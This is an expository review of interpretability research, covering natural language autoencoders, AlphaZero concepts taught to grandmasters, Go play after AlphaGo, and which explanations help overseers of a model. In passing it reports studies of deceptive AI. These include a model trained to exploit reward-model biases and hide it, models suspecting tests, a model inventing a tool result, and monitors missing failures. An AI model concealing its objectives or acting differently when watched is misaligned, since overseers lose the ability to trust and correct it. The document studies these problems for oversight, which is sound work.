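Denamganaï measured how much a text's ability to identify an activation can differ from its ability to explain it. The experiment compared pairs of texts by checking which one led the reconstructor to a closer match with the real activation. The text from the right conversation gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with text from a different conversation. Another model then changed one claim in each explanation. For a conversation about trademark compliance, for example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original text gave a closer match than the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 conversations, the margin of error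 runs from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

The angle between the reconstruction and the real activation explains why. It was already about 22 degrees. A single false claim added 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78. A reworded true account could therefore score worse than a false one that kept nearly all the original wording.

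The experiment could exaggerate the failure because it treated the verbalizer's original text as true, although such texts often contain invented details. If the conversation never mentioned trademarks or copyright, we have no reason to expect either word to produce a better reconstruction. The experiment also covered only claims checkable against the conversation, so it doesn't show how the reconstructor would handle claims about plans or methods.

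Some of the lost information may be recoverable. In a related test, Denamganaï trained a small classifier on the reconstructor's output to distinguish original explanations from reworded ones. The classifier scored 0.903 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while measuring closeness alone scored 0.533. Nobody has yet tried the classifier on the false claims.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

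The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world, and that knowledge can end up in its explanations. If an activation showed that a model had just read about Lisbon, a verbalizer could mention the river Tagus even if the model under study didn't know which river runs through the city. Denamganaï describes a study of this problem, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Millicent Li and colleagues (2026). It found that a system could pass the existing tests of verbalizers when given the original text but no activations, and that verbalizers often reported their own knowledge instead of the other model's.

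In one of the best-known successes, an auditing experiment, a natural language autoencoder helped find a hidden objective that its own training text had never mentioned. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the autoencoder from a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained the objective. This is not a drawback for an auditor, who can use any method that reveals the objective, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the information came from the activation.

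Denamganaï also reports a study in which Audrey Anurin gave explanations from one open model's verbalizer to a different model's reconstructor. They still worked fairly well, though the loss was equivalent to undoing 20 to 60 per cent of what reinforcement learning had added. Anurin concluded that these autoencoders are largely summarizers of their input, because a sensible summary of the prompt helps rebuild any model's activations. A distinction peculiar to one model would be hard to convey in this way, so it could only be in the part that didn't transfer.

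There is some evidence on the other side. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period when a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen guessed better from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. The explanations brought out information that Qwen had picked up but could not report when asked.

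However, age, period and native language are familiar human categories, and the text contained clues to them. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen. The experiment shows that a verbalizer can describe something the model under study fails to report, but it doesn't test whether a verbalizer could describe something people have no word for.

### Attempts to improve the translation

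Bazzani and Mossing also tried several changes to the design. The original method reads a single layer, so it can miss information that is clearer in other layers. When they gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, it got better at detecting a concept they had injected at layer 12. They then added a summary of the activations at earlier positions in the text, which improved results on the test about the age of books but made little difference to most other tests.

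To reduce invented details, the researchers added a short final training stage in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague, writing something like "academic event" instead of naming a university. The reward covered only claims that Claude could check against the text or its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalized, so the improved accuracy is no reason to trust them more.

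A verbalizer can also achieve a good reconstruction by copying the original text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive positions, its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, up from 2.8. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. This is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for Claude, though the models and texts were different.

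The changes did not help with questions about why a model gave an answer. In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose that option, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. They then checked whether another model could infer this from the verbalizer's text. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training and stayed flat for the other 400, and none of the new designs raised it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

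For some other questions, more training made the explanations worse. The researchers had Qwen answer mathematics problems without writing out its working and checked whether the explanations named a plausible technique, such as a formula for the roots of an equation. The explanations named one more often during the first 100 rounds of training and less often after that, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Naming a technique may help little in rebuilding an activation, in which case the verbalizer gets more reward for writing something else instead.

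## Can people learn concepts that a machine formed first?

Chess coaches often teach an idea without defining it. They show a pupil several positions that call for the idea, let the pupil look for the best move in each, and then reveal the answers. People might learn a concept from a neural network in the same way, without a verbalizer to translate it into English. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four of the world's strongest chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), first released as a preprint in 2023.

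Although AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found in its activations many concepts that chess players already use. Schut and colleagues wanted to know what other concepts the activations contained.

### Finding a concept and checking that it is new

AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chances, and a search that uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. In any position, the search ends with one preferred line of play and many that it rated lower. The researchers reasoned that if the preferred line follows a plan, some pattern in the activations should be stronger along it than along a rejected line. To find such a pattern, they looked for the vector v that solves

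minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of the rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the entries in v, keeps most of them at zero. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the calculation must also exclude that, for instance by requiring a minimum gap.) Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality.

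They applied this to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions should depend on things AlphaZero learned late in training. Many of the vectors would still stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected more positions in which it separated the preferred line from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000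 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and recorded the activations. In the two layers they chose to study, AlphaZero's games varied along 5 and 3 per cent more independent directions than the grandmasters' games did. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a fixed number of directions taken from one set of games or the other:

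novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a vector only if this value was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original vectors passed both filters.

A positive score means that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may already know the pattern. A grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely play it because opponents prevent it. The score is therefore only indirect evidence of novelty, and the players' reactions are a useful second check.

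### Four grandmasters

The four players were in the top 0.004 per cent of rated players worldwide, and all held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, which the researchers never named or described to them. In the first phase, the players tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept. In the second, they studied the same positions together with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new positions for the same concepts.

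| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

"Correct" means the player chose AlphaZero's move. The 15 in the last row may be a misprint for 16, because the researchers give the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. Together, the players' correct answers rose from a quarter of the positions to nearly half. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

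The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the published account. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But eight scores rose, three stayed the same and two fell. By the usual formula, changes with that pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5.5 per cent of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

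The study also lacked a control for practice. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of one concept, it also got better at random positions, so part of what it learned was general. The grandmasters may likewise have noticed that AlphaZero's answers tend to be slow, unnatural-looking moves, and looked for such moves in the final test. The researchers mention this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, because they routinely search for surprising ideas. A comparison group that spent the same time on AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could have shown whether this happened. Luck may also partly explain why the player who began with no correct answers gained the most and the player who began with six gained the least.

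### What the concepts were

In one of the positions, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, where it tempted Black to drive it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only apparent effect of the detour was that Black's pawn had moved. Three moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. With the pawn advanced, Black's king was exposed and White stood better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost.

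In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn beside its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept called the idea useful but "not natural", and went from solving none of four positions to solving two. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They add that this description may not capture the concept fully, and that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts and found links to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to the recapture of pieces, but such links only show what tends to accompany the concept.

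All the parts of these plans have names. Chess players have provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens for centuries, but AlphaZero does so at surprising moments. The researchers suggest that people learn to associate ideas with particular kinds of position, while AlphaZero applies them more freely, with less concern for the value of the pieces. The concepts the grandmasters encountered therefore look more like new combinations of familiar ideas than distinctions with no human counterpart.

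Other parts of a chess network may be less familiar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But those layers might instead store the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or discard them once they are no longer needed. Nobody has tried to teach people what those layers contain.

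### Learning before anyone can say what was learned

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they learned them before anybody could state them. The researchers could identify each concept by its vector and supply as many examples as they liked, but they had no definition. English speakers also learned from examples to put "big" before "red". A missing definition is therefore weak evidence that people can't learn a concept, and they can look for a definition after they have learned to use it. A player who can recognise the right positions can compare near misses, propose a rule and notice where it fails.

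The grandmasters gave an answer before they saw AlphaZero's move and the play that followed. The railway company could give its clerk similar practice with feature 2071. For each complaint, she would guess whether the feature was active, learn whether she was right, and see how the model handled the complaint when the researchers suppressed the feature.

A drawback of teaching by example is that many rules can fit the same examples. A player who learned "retreat the bishop when there is a pawn to provoke" and one who learned something closer to AlphaZero's concept might both solve two positions out of four. Telling them apart would require positions chosen so that the two rules give different answers, and Schut and colleagues did not include any.

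### What Go players did after AlphaGo

Move 37 is the best-known case of a machine playing a move that experts would have dismissed. In its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players usually played shoulder hits on the fourth line, because pressing from the fifth lets the opponent build solid territory on the fourth. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in ten thousand, and it went on to win the game.

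Players had a name for the move before AlphaGo made it, but they had not judged it to be good in that position. To show that AlphaGo's choice rests on a general concept, someone would have to find other positions where the same pattern in the network favours a similar move, as the chess researchers did with their concept vectors.

Professional Go games provide evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They rated the moves with KataGo, a program much stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the best move it found. The smaller the difference, the higher the move scored on the researchers'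 Decision Quality Index.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in their records of earlier games, and subtracted its number from 60. A game scored 50 if its first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but its first ten had not. One would expect these scores to fall over time, because every game leaves fewer new sequences for later players.

For 66 years, the quality of professional play hardly changed. It then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Novelty rose sharply at the same time. To see how the two were related, the researchers fitted the formula

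quality = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × After × Novel + controls,

where After is 1 for moves played once the programs had arrived, Novel is 1 for the move that made a game new, and both are otherwise 0. The controls allow for differences between players and between stages of the game. Familiar moves thus improved by 0.598 points, and novel ones by 0.598 + 0.515 = 1.113. Before the programs, a novel move scored 0.608 points below a familiar one. Afterwards, it scored only 0.093 below. On these figures, leaving known paths became much less costly, though it still brought no advantage on average.

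Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised what the programs play. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but quality also rose among the other 60 per cent. It rose for moves 21 to 50 as well, when players could no longer be reciting a whole game, because 99 per cent of games differ from every earlier game by move 21. Players also gave better replies when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. Novel moves also came earlier in games, even when they were not the moves KataGo would have chosen.

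These results make pure recitation unlikely, but players could still have copied smaller patterns. The same corner pattern can appear in a Go game while the rest of the board is new, so a player who had memorised a program's most common corner patterns could use them in games that no one had played before. If the player had memorised the program's second choices as well as its first, they would pass most of the tests without having learned a general concept. The study also didn't examine the inside of any network, so even if players did learn new concepts, it can't show that these were the program's.

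Other explanations also fit the timing. Shin and colleagues compared one period with another but had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Lee Sedol said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more", and harder study could raise quality by itself. Rating people with a program also risks counting imitation of its style as skill. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), eases that concern somewhat. In nearly a million moves from human games, the average gap between the player's move and the one the program judged best was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. The gap is therefore related to winning, but the two groups overlap too much for it to be of much use in judging a single move.

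### Outside board games

Board games are an unusually good place to try this. The rules are fixed, so a position means the same thing to a player and to a program. Centuries of recorded chess give a fair estimate of what people already know, and ratings measure how well anyone plays. The program's search supplies better and worse continuations to compare, and playing them out shows whether a plan works. Grandmasters have spent their lives learning to see patterns in positions, so they already have most of the background that a new concept needs. The railway company has no similar score for checking which complaints should activate feature 2071, and no one with a grandmaster's level of expertise in reading them.

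Comparable experiments in language, science or mathematics are hard to find. The closest examples are in mathematics, where nine mathematicians checked and explained the OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and Xie extended a lemma from one of the later manuscripts. But they worked from written arguments, so the new idea was already in words, and nobody measured what they could do before and after studying them.

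Neural networks have found distinctions in scientific data that experts did not know were there. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google (2018) trained a network to tell whether a patient was male or female from a photograph of the back of the eye. It scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and eye doctors had not known that these photographs showed a patient's sex. Doctors already knew the category but would have to learn its visual signs. They could practise on photographs, seeing the answer after each guess, and a test on new patients would show whether they had learned to see the signs the network used or some other sign.

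Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a high probability. A similar test for language could try to teach people the same word. They would read pairs of answers, guess which one Gemini assigns a higher probability, and be told after each guess whether they were right. A second group would train on a different distinction and then take the same final test, to check whether general practice explains any improvement.

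### A result that would divide the positions

Suppose chess players who studied one of AlphaZero's concepts solved 18 of 20 new positions, while players who spent the same time on other AlphaZero positions solved 8. Suppose the first group then wrote instructions for a third group, who saw no examples. If the third group also solved about 18, existing language would have been enough to convey the concept.

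If the third group stayed at 8, the writers could revise the instructions and test them on new readers. If several teams kept failing for years, while each new set of players still learned the concept easily from examples, it would be reasonable to conclude that experts can use the concept reliably but can't put it into words. A defender of existing language could still say that a longer description exists. But the result would favour those who want new words, since players could name the concept and teach the name by examples.

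A concept that nobody could learn even from examples would be a problem for both of those views. The evidence would be strongest if a weaker network learned the concept quickly from the same positions, because that would show that the examples contain enough information. Players would need far more time than the four grandmasters had. They would also need to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which Schut and colleagues suggest for future work. Their filters discarded every concept that the weaker network did not learn, which makes a concept that people can't learn harder to find, but all 13 concepts in the experiment had passed that test. On five of the 13, the grandmaster did no better after studying. With four positions per concept, that could easily be bad luck, and an easy way to check would be to give those five to other grandmasters with more positions and more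 time.

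## What makes an explanation useful to a person overseeing a model

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts to play better chess, but the manager in charge of the railway company's complaint sorter wants an explanation because she is accountable for what the model does. However accurate an explanation is, it helps her only if she can act on it, and one that is only partly right may still help.

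A person overseeing a model that handles complaints must predict how it will handle future ones, find the cause when something goes wrong, choose a correction, and know when the explanation no longer applies. Researchers can test how much an explanation helps with each task by comparing overseers who have it with overseers who don't.

| Task | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Overseers guess the model's response to new inputs. The score is the share they get right. |
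| Find the cause of a fault | Researchers plant a fault with a known cause. The score is the share of overseers who name that cause. |
| Choose a correction | Overseers pick one of several changes to the model. The score is how much the fault shrinks on new inputs, less any damage to other behaviour. |
| Know what the explanation leaves out | Overseers mark the inputs on which they expect the explanation to fail. The score is how much more often it fails on marked inputs than on unmarked ones. |

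Researchers call the gain in prediction simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calculates it as

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The subtraction matters because overseers can often guess well without an explanation. If the model refers nine in ten complaints about injuries to a human agent, an overseer can be right 90 per cent of the time by always guessing "referred".

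An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. If the manager knows that feature 2071 promotes referral, she knows what to suppress when too many complaints go to human agents, but this doesn't help her predict which complaints those will be.

### Two accounts of the same sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but its features showed a rough estimate of the total and a separate path for the last digit. Suppose the railway company uses a model like this to add up refunds, and the manager has to decide which totals to check by hand.

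The manager finds the account of carrying easier to read because she learned that method at school. She has to think about the accurate account before she can see why its method works. Both accounts give the same answer for sums that the model gets right, so she can only tell them apart by what they predict about its mistakes.

If the model carries digits, an obvious mistake is to drop the carried 1. It would then get 85 for 36 + 59, which is 10 too low. This can only happen when the last digits add up to 10 or more, so the model shouldn't make this mistake on 31 + 54.

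In the accurate account, the model has an estimate E of the true total S, and it picks the number closest to E that has the right last digit. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the answer is right as long as

|E − S| < 5.

Claude's estimate of about 92 was close enough to 95 to give the right answer. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, because 85 is 4 away from 89 and 95 is 6 away. An estimate of 101 would have led to 105. This kind of error doesn't depend on carrying, so it can also happen with 31 + 54.

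| Sum | Correct total | Forgotten carry | Estimate 6 too low | Estimate 6 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 31 + 54 | 85 | Nothing to forget | 75 | 95 |

If the manager sees the model add 36 and 59 and get 85, the mistake fits both accounts and will seem to confirm the one she already believes. She may then check only sums that involve a carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more. If all pairs are equally common and bad estimates are just as likely without a carry, she will miss 55 per cent of the mistakes that bad estimates cause.

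She may also overlook the riskiest totals. If the estimate is typically off by 3 per cent, it will be off by about 3 for a total of 95, which is harmless, but by 9 for a total of 300, which gives a wrong answer. More training on carrying would be the wrong fix, and it would be better to give the model a calculator for large refunds.

These are deductions from the two accounts, and anyone could check them by giving the model a few thousand sums. The accurate account may not apply to other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found features for numbers ending in 91 when Claude Opus 4.6 worked out a sum whose answer was 491. If that model gets the last two digits right, its possible answers are 100 apart. Its estimate could then be off by almost 50 without causing a mistake, and any wrong answer would be off by a multiple of 100.

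### Predicting what a model will do

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the prediction test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

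The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also answered the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. These explanations did badly on the last test in the table because people became much more confident in their predictions but not much more accurate.

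Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from allowing the models not to guess. When people and a model judged the same items, their predictions matched only about 60 per cent of the time, so an explanation that helps a model predict may be of little use to a person.

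Most of the newer evidence comes from tests on models rather than people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that rewriting explanations more fluently did not reliably help a model predict another model's answers. Plain templates that pointed to the most influential sentence in the source text were more useful.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help with prediction. One case used a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

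The researchers collected 1,294 claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour of Gemma. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim was true, first from the conversation alone and then with help from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the tools helped. Across the main runs and all the variations, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were similar for claims about a second model, and when models from OpenAI and Google did the judging.

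The tools' text usually included both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. For true claims, the autoencoder's text explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This is a serious weakness because an overseer needs to know what would happen if something were different. A single activation may not contain this information, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest, or the tools may fail to extract it.

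Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour in ordinary sentences. The explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong, which misled stronger models.

Anyone who can run an edited prompt has no need to predict the result, as Karvonen and colleagues admit. The manager can likewise send the model a made-up complaint and see what happens. But testing is a poor way to rule out rare faults. If n randomly chosen complaints produce no failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

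3/n.

If an overseer tests a model on 1,000 complaints without finding a fault, the model probably fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. The overseer would need about 300,000 such results to rule out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 complaints, and they would cover only the kinds of complaint tested.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that text from its autoencoders suggested Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. If the text is right, good test results are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

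### Finding a hidden cause

The most direct evidence about finding causes comes from an auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to misbehave. Chatbots often learn from a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers, and they can learn to exploit its biases. To train Claude to do this, researchers invented a scientific paper listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude on documents about the paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

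An auditor had to discover that Claude knew about these biases and was exploiting them. The auditor could talk to Claude, and in some runs it could also search the training data, use a sparse autoencoder, or read text from a natural language autoencoder, which sometimes invents details. Anthropic reports that, without the training data, auditors succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when they had this text and in less than 3 per cent when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools.

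Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. The researchers had trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text that did not mention the invented paper, but only the natural language autoencoder had started as a copy of the audited model.

The text did not help in every setting. Auditors that could search only the documents from the first stage of training found the invented paper almost immediately, and for them the text was nearly a distraction. The text also made little difference to how many of Claude's odd behaviours the auditors found. It mostly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed with its cause. When the researchers read activations from a later layer, the text mentioned particular biases but not reward models.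 An auditor who had only that layer could not tell what was missing.

All the auditors were language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions the researchers had adjusted to match their own grades on 22 of them. Unlike a person, a model can read thousands of explanations without tiring. The experiment can't show whether a person would be better at spotting invented details or would be misled by them, as some of Hong and Roth's volunteers were by GPT-4.

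Researchers have given interpretability tools to people, but only in small studies. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had five PhD students spend half an hour investigating a model that sorts news articles by topic. The tool listed the features most strongly associated with each type of mistake. The students liked it, but they could not interpret some features and could not activate others with their own text. One difficulty was that the tool showed only a short snippet around each active word, though words outside it could affect the feature. The researchers asked for the students' opinions but did not compare how many faults people found with and without the tool. *DECODE* (2026) describes a tool for working out why automatic labels fail. Only three experts tried it, too few to estimate a success rate.

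Even when a tool leads an overseer to the right cause, the overseer might have thought of it without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues took four strange behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of their autoencoder, including Claude's sudden replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. The right answer was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. In such cases, an overseer needs a way to test guesses more than a way to produce them. This objection applies less to the auditing experiment, because auditors without the text almost never succeeded.

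### What a label's score measures

An overseer who uses a sparse autoencoder depends on the labels of its features. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual way of scoring labels when they had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A label's score was the correlation between the neuron's actual activity and the activity GPT-4 predicted from the label.

In later work, the predictor often has to predict only whether a feature is active in a passage. *C²R* (2026) compared the predictions of three people with those of GPT-5-mini for 30 features, and the model's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. But if a feature is inactive in most passages, two predictors can agree nearly always by mostly answering "inactive". Scores based on the people's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with scores based on the model's, which is good but leaves room for disagreement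 about particular labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a program that displays each label's score beside it, so that users can see which labels to trust least.

A label can score highly and still be wrong about what a feature responds to. Suppose another feature in the complaint sorter is active when a customer has complained before. Of 100 test complaints, 50 come from such customers, and 47 of those quote a reference number. Only 2 of the other 50 complaints quote one. The label "quotes a reference number" is right about 95 of the 100 complaints and scores 0.90.

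If the company changes its form so that every complaint has a reference number, the label will be wrong about every first-time complaint. Only five complaints in the earlier test could have revealed the error: three repeat complaints without a number and two first-time complaints with one. To find out what the feature responds to, researchers need to write many more complaints of these two kinds. A larger sample of ordinary complaints would mostly add cases where both explanations agree.

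More generally, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that what the passages that activate a feature most have in common may not be what the feature represents. Labels based on those passages can also miss how the feature affects the model's output. A label could perfectly predict when feature 2071 is active without indicating that the feature sends complaints to a human agent.

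### Acting on a state that nobody can interpret

The manager can use feature 2071 without any label. If v is its direction and h an activation, she can have software raise an alarm whenever

v · h > t,

where t is a threshold chosen from past complaints. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. She can also amplify and suppress the feature in each new version of the model, to check that it still has the same effect, or suppress it permanently. For all of this, she only needs a reliable designation.

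Steering experiments support this approach. Researchers often find a direction by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of examples from its average on another. Adding that direction to the model's activations can be enough to change its behaviour. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that how easily people can interpret a feature only weakly predicts how useful it is for steering.

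The manager could even decide whether to suppress feature 2071 without learning what it means. She could suppress it for a random half of complaints and compare the results for the two groups of customers. If the group with the feature suppressed got equally good replies and fewer of its complaints went to human agents, suppression would look like an easy improvement.

But suppose the feature responds, among other things, to signs of a faulty door that has not yet hurt anyone. A three-month trial might find no harm because no accident happened during it. If the manager knew what the feature responded to, she would have a reason to reject the change before anyone got hurt.

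A monitor has a similar weakness. The model might start making the same mistake in a way that doesn't involve feature 2071, or later training might change the feature's direction. In either case the monitor would raise no alarm, just as when nothing is wrong. Running the monitor on known failures would reveal some of these problems. But to invent new cases that the monitor should catch, the manager needs some idea of what it detects and why that matters.

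Interpretation has its own risk, because a manager who believes a wrong label will look for failures in the wrong places. Designation should be enough when the effects of a decision appear quickly and are easy to reverse, as when she changes how many staff are on duty. It is not enough when the harm could be rare, delayed or serious, because she can't wait for the results of a trial.

Choosing a correction also takes more than finding where a model stores something, because the best layer to change can depend on the method used. *Behemoth* (2026) studied how to remove facts from models trained on artificial data. It tested which layers mattered using activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Among the MLPs, the results pointed to the first layer, at the words naming the fact's subject. That layer was the best place to apply an editing method called ROME, but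 retraining part of the model worked better on the last layers.

### What an overseer can afford to read

Natural language autoencoders write about 500 tokens for each activation. A conversation of 10,000 tokens would produce 5 million tokens of explanation for a single layer. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take a person about 250 hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that covering every token becomes impractical even for a computer when conversations exceed roughly that length. A probe or a sparse autoencoder needs only simple arithmetic at each token, so it could cover far more text.

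Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions to read by averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. With stretches of 64 tokens, the same conversation would need 157 descriptions, or about four hours of reading. How much information this loses depends on what the overseer is looking for. In one experiment, a model had to look something up with a broken tool and made up the result. Signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the stretch became longer than the passage. In another, a model was keeping a word secret, and signs of the word appeared mostly at the start of its reply, so longer stretches made it harder to find.

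An overseer could use a monitor that takes little compute to choose which activations to describe. The descriptions would help her understand the cases the monitor flagged, but she would learn nothing about the cases it did not flag.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes much less work than describing every activation. But this written reasoning may become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

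People can misjudge such reasoning even when it is clear. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning of two models on simple arithmetic problems. For a given sentence, the participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

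In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". When the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." was deleted from earlier in its reasoning, the model instead planned what to work out first. Deleting an earlier sentence that gives the distance made no difference, although that sentence seems the more obvious cause.

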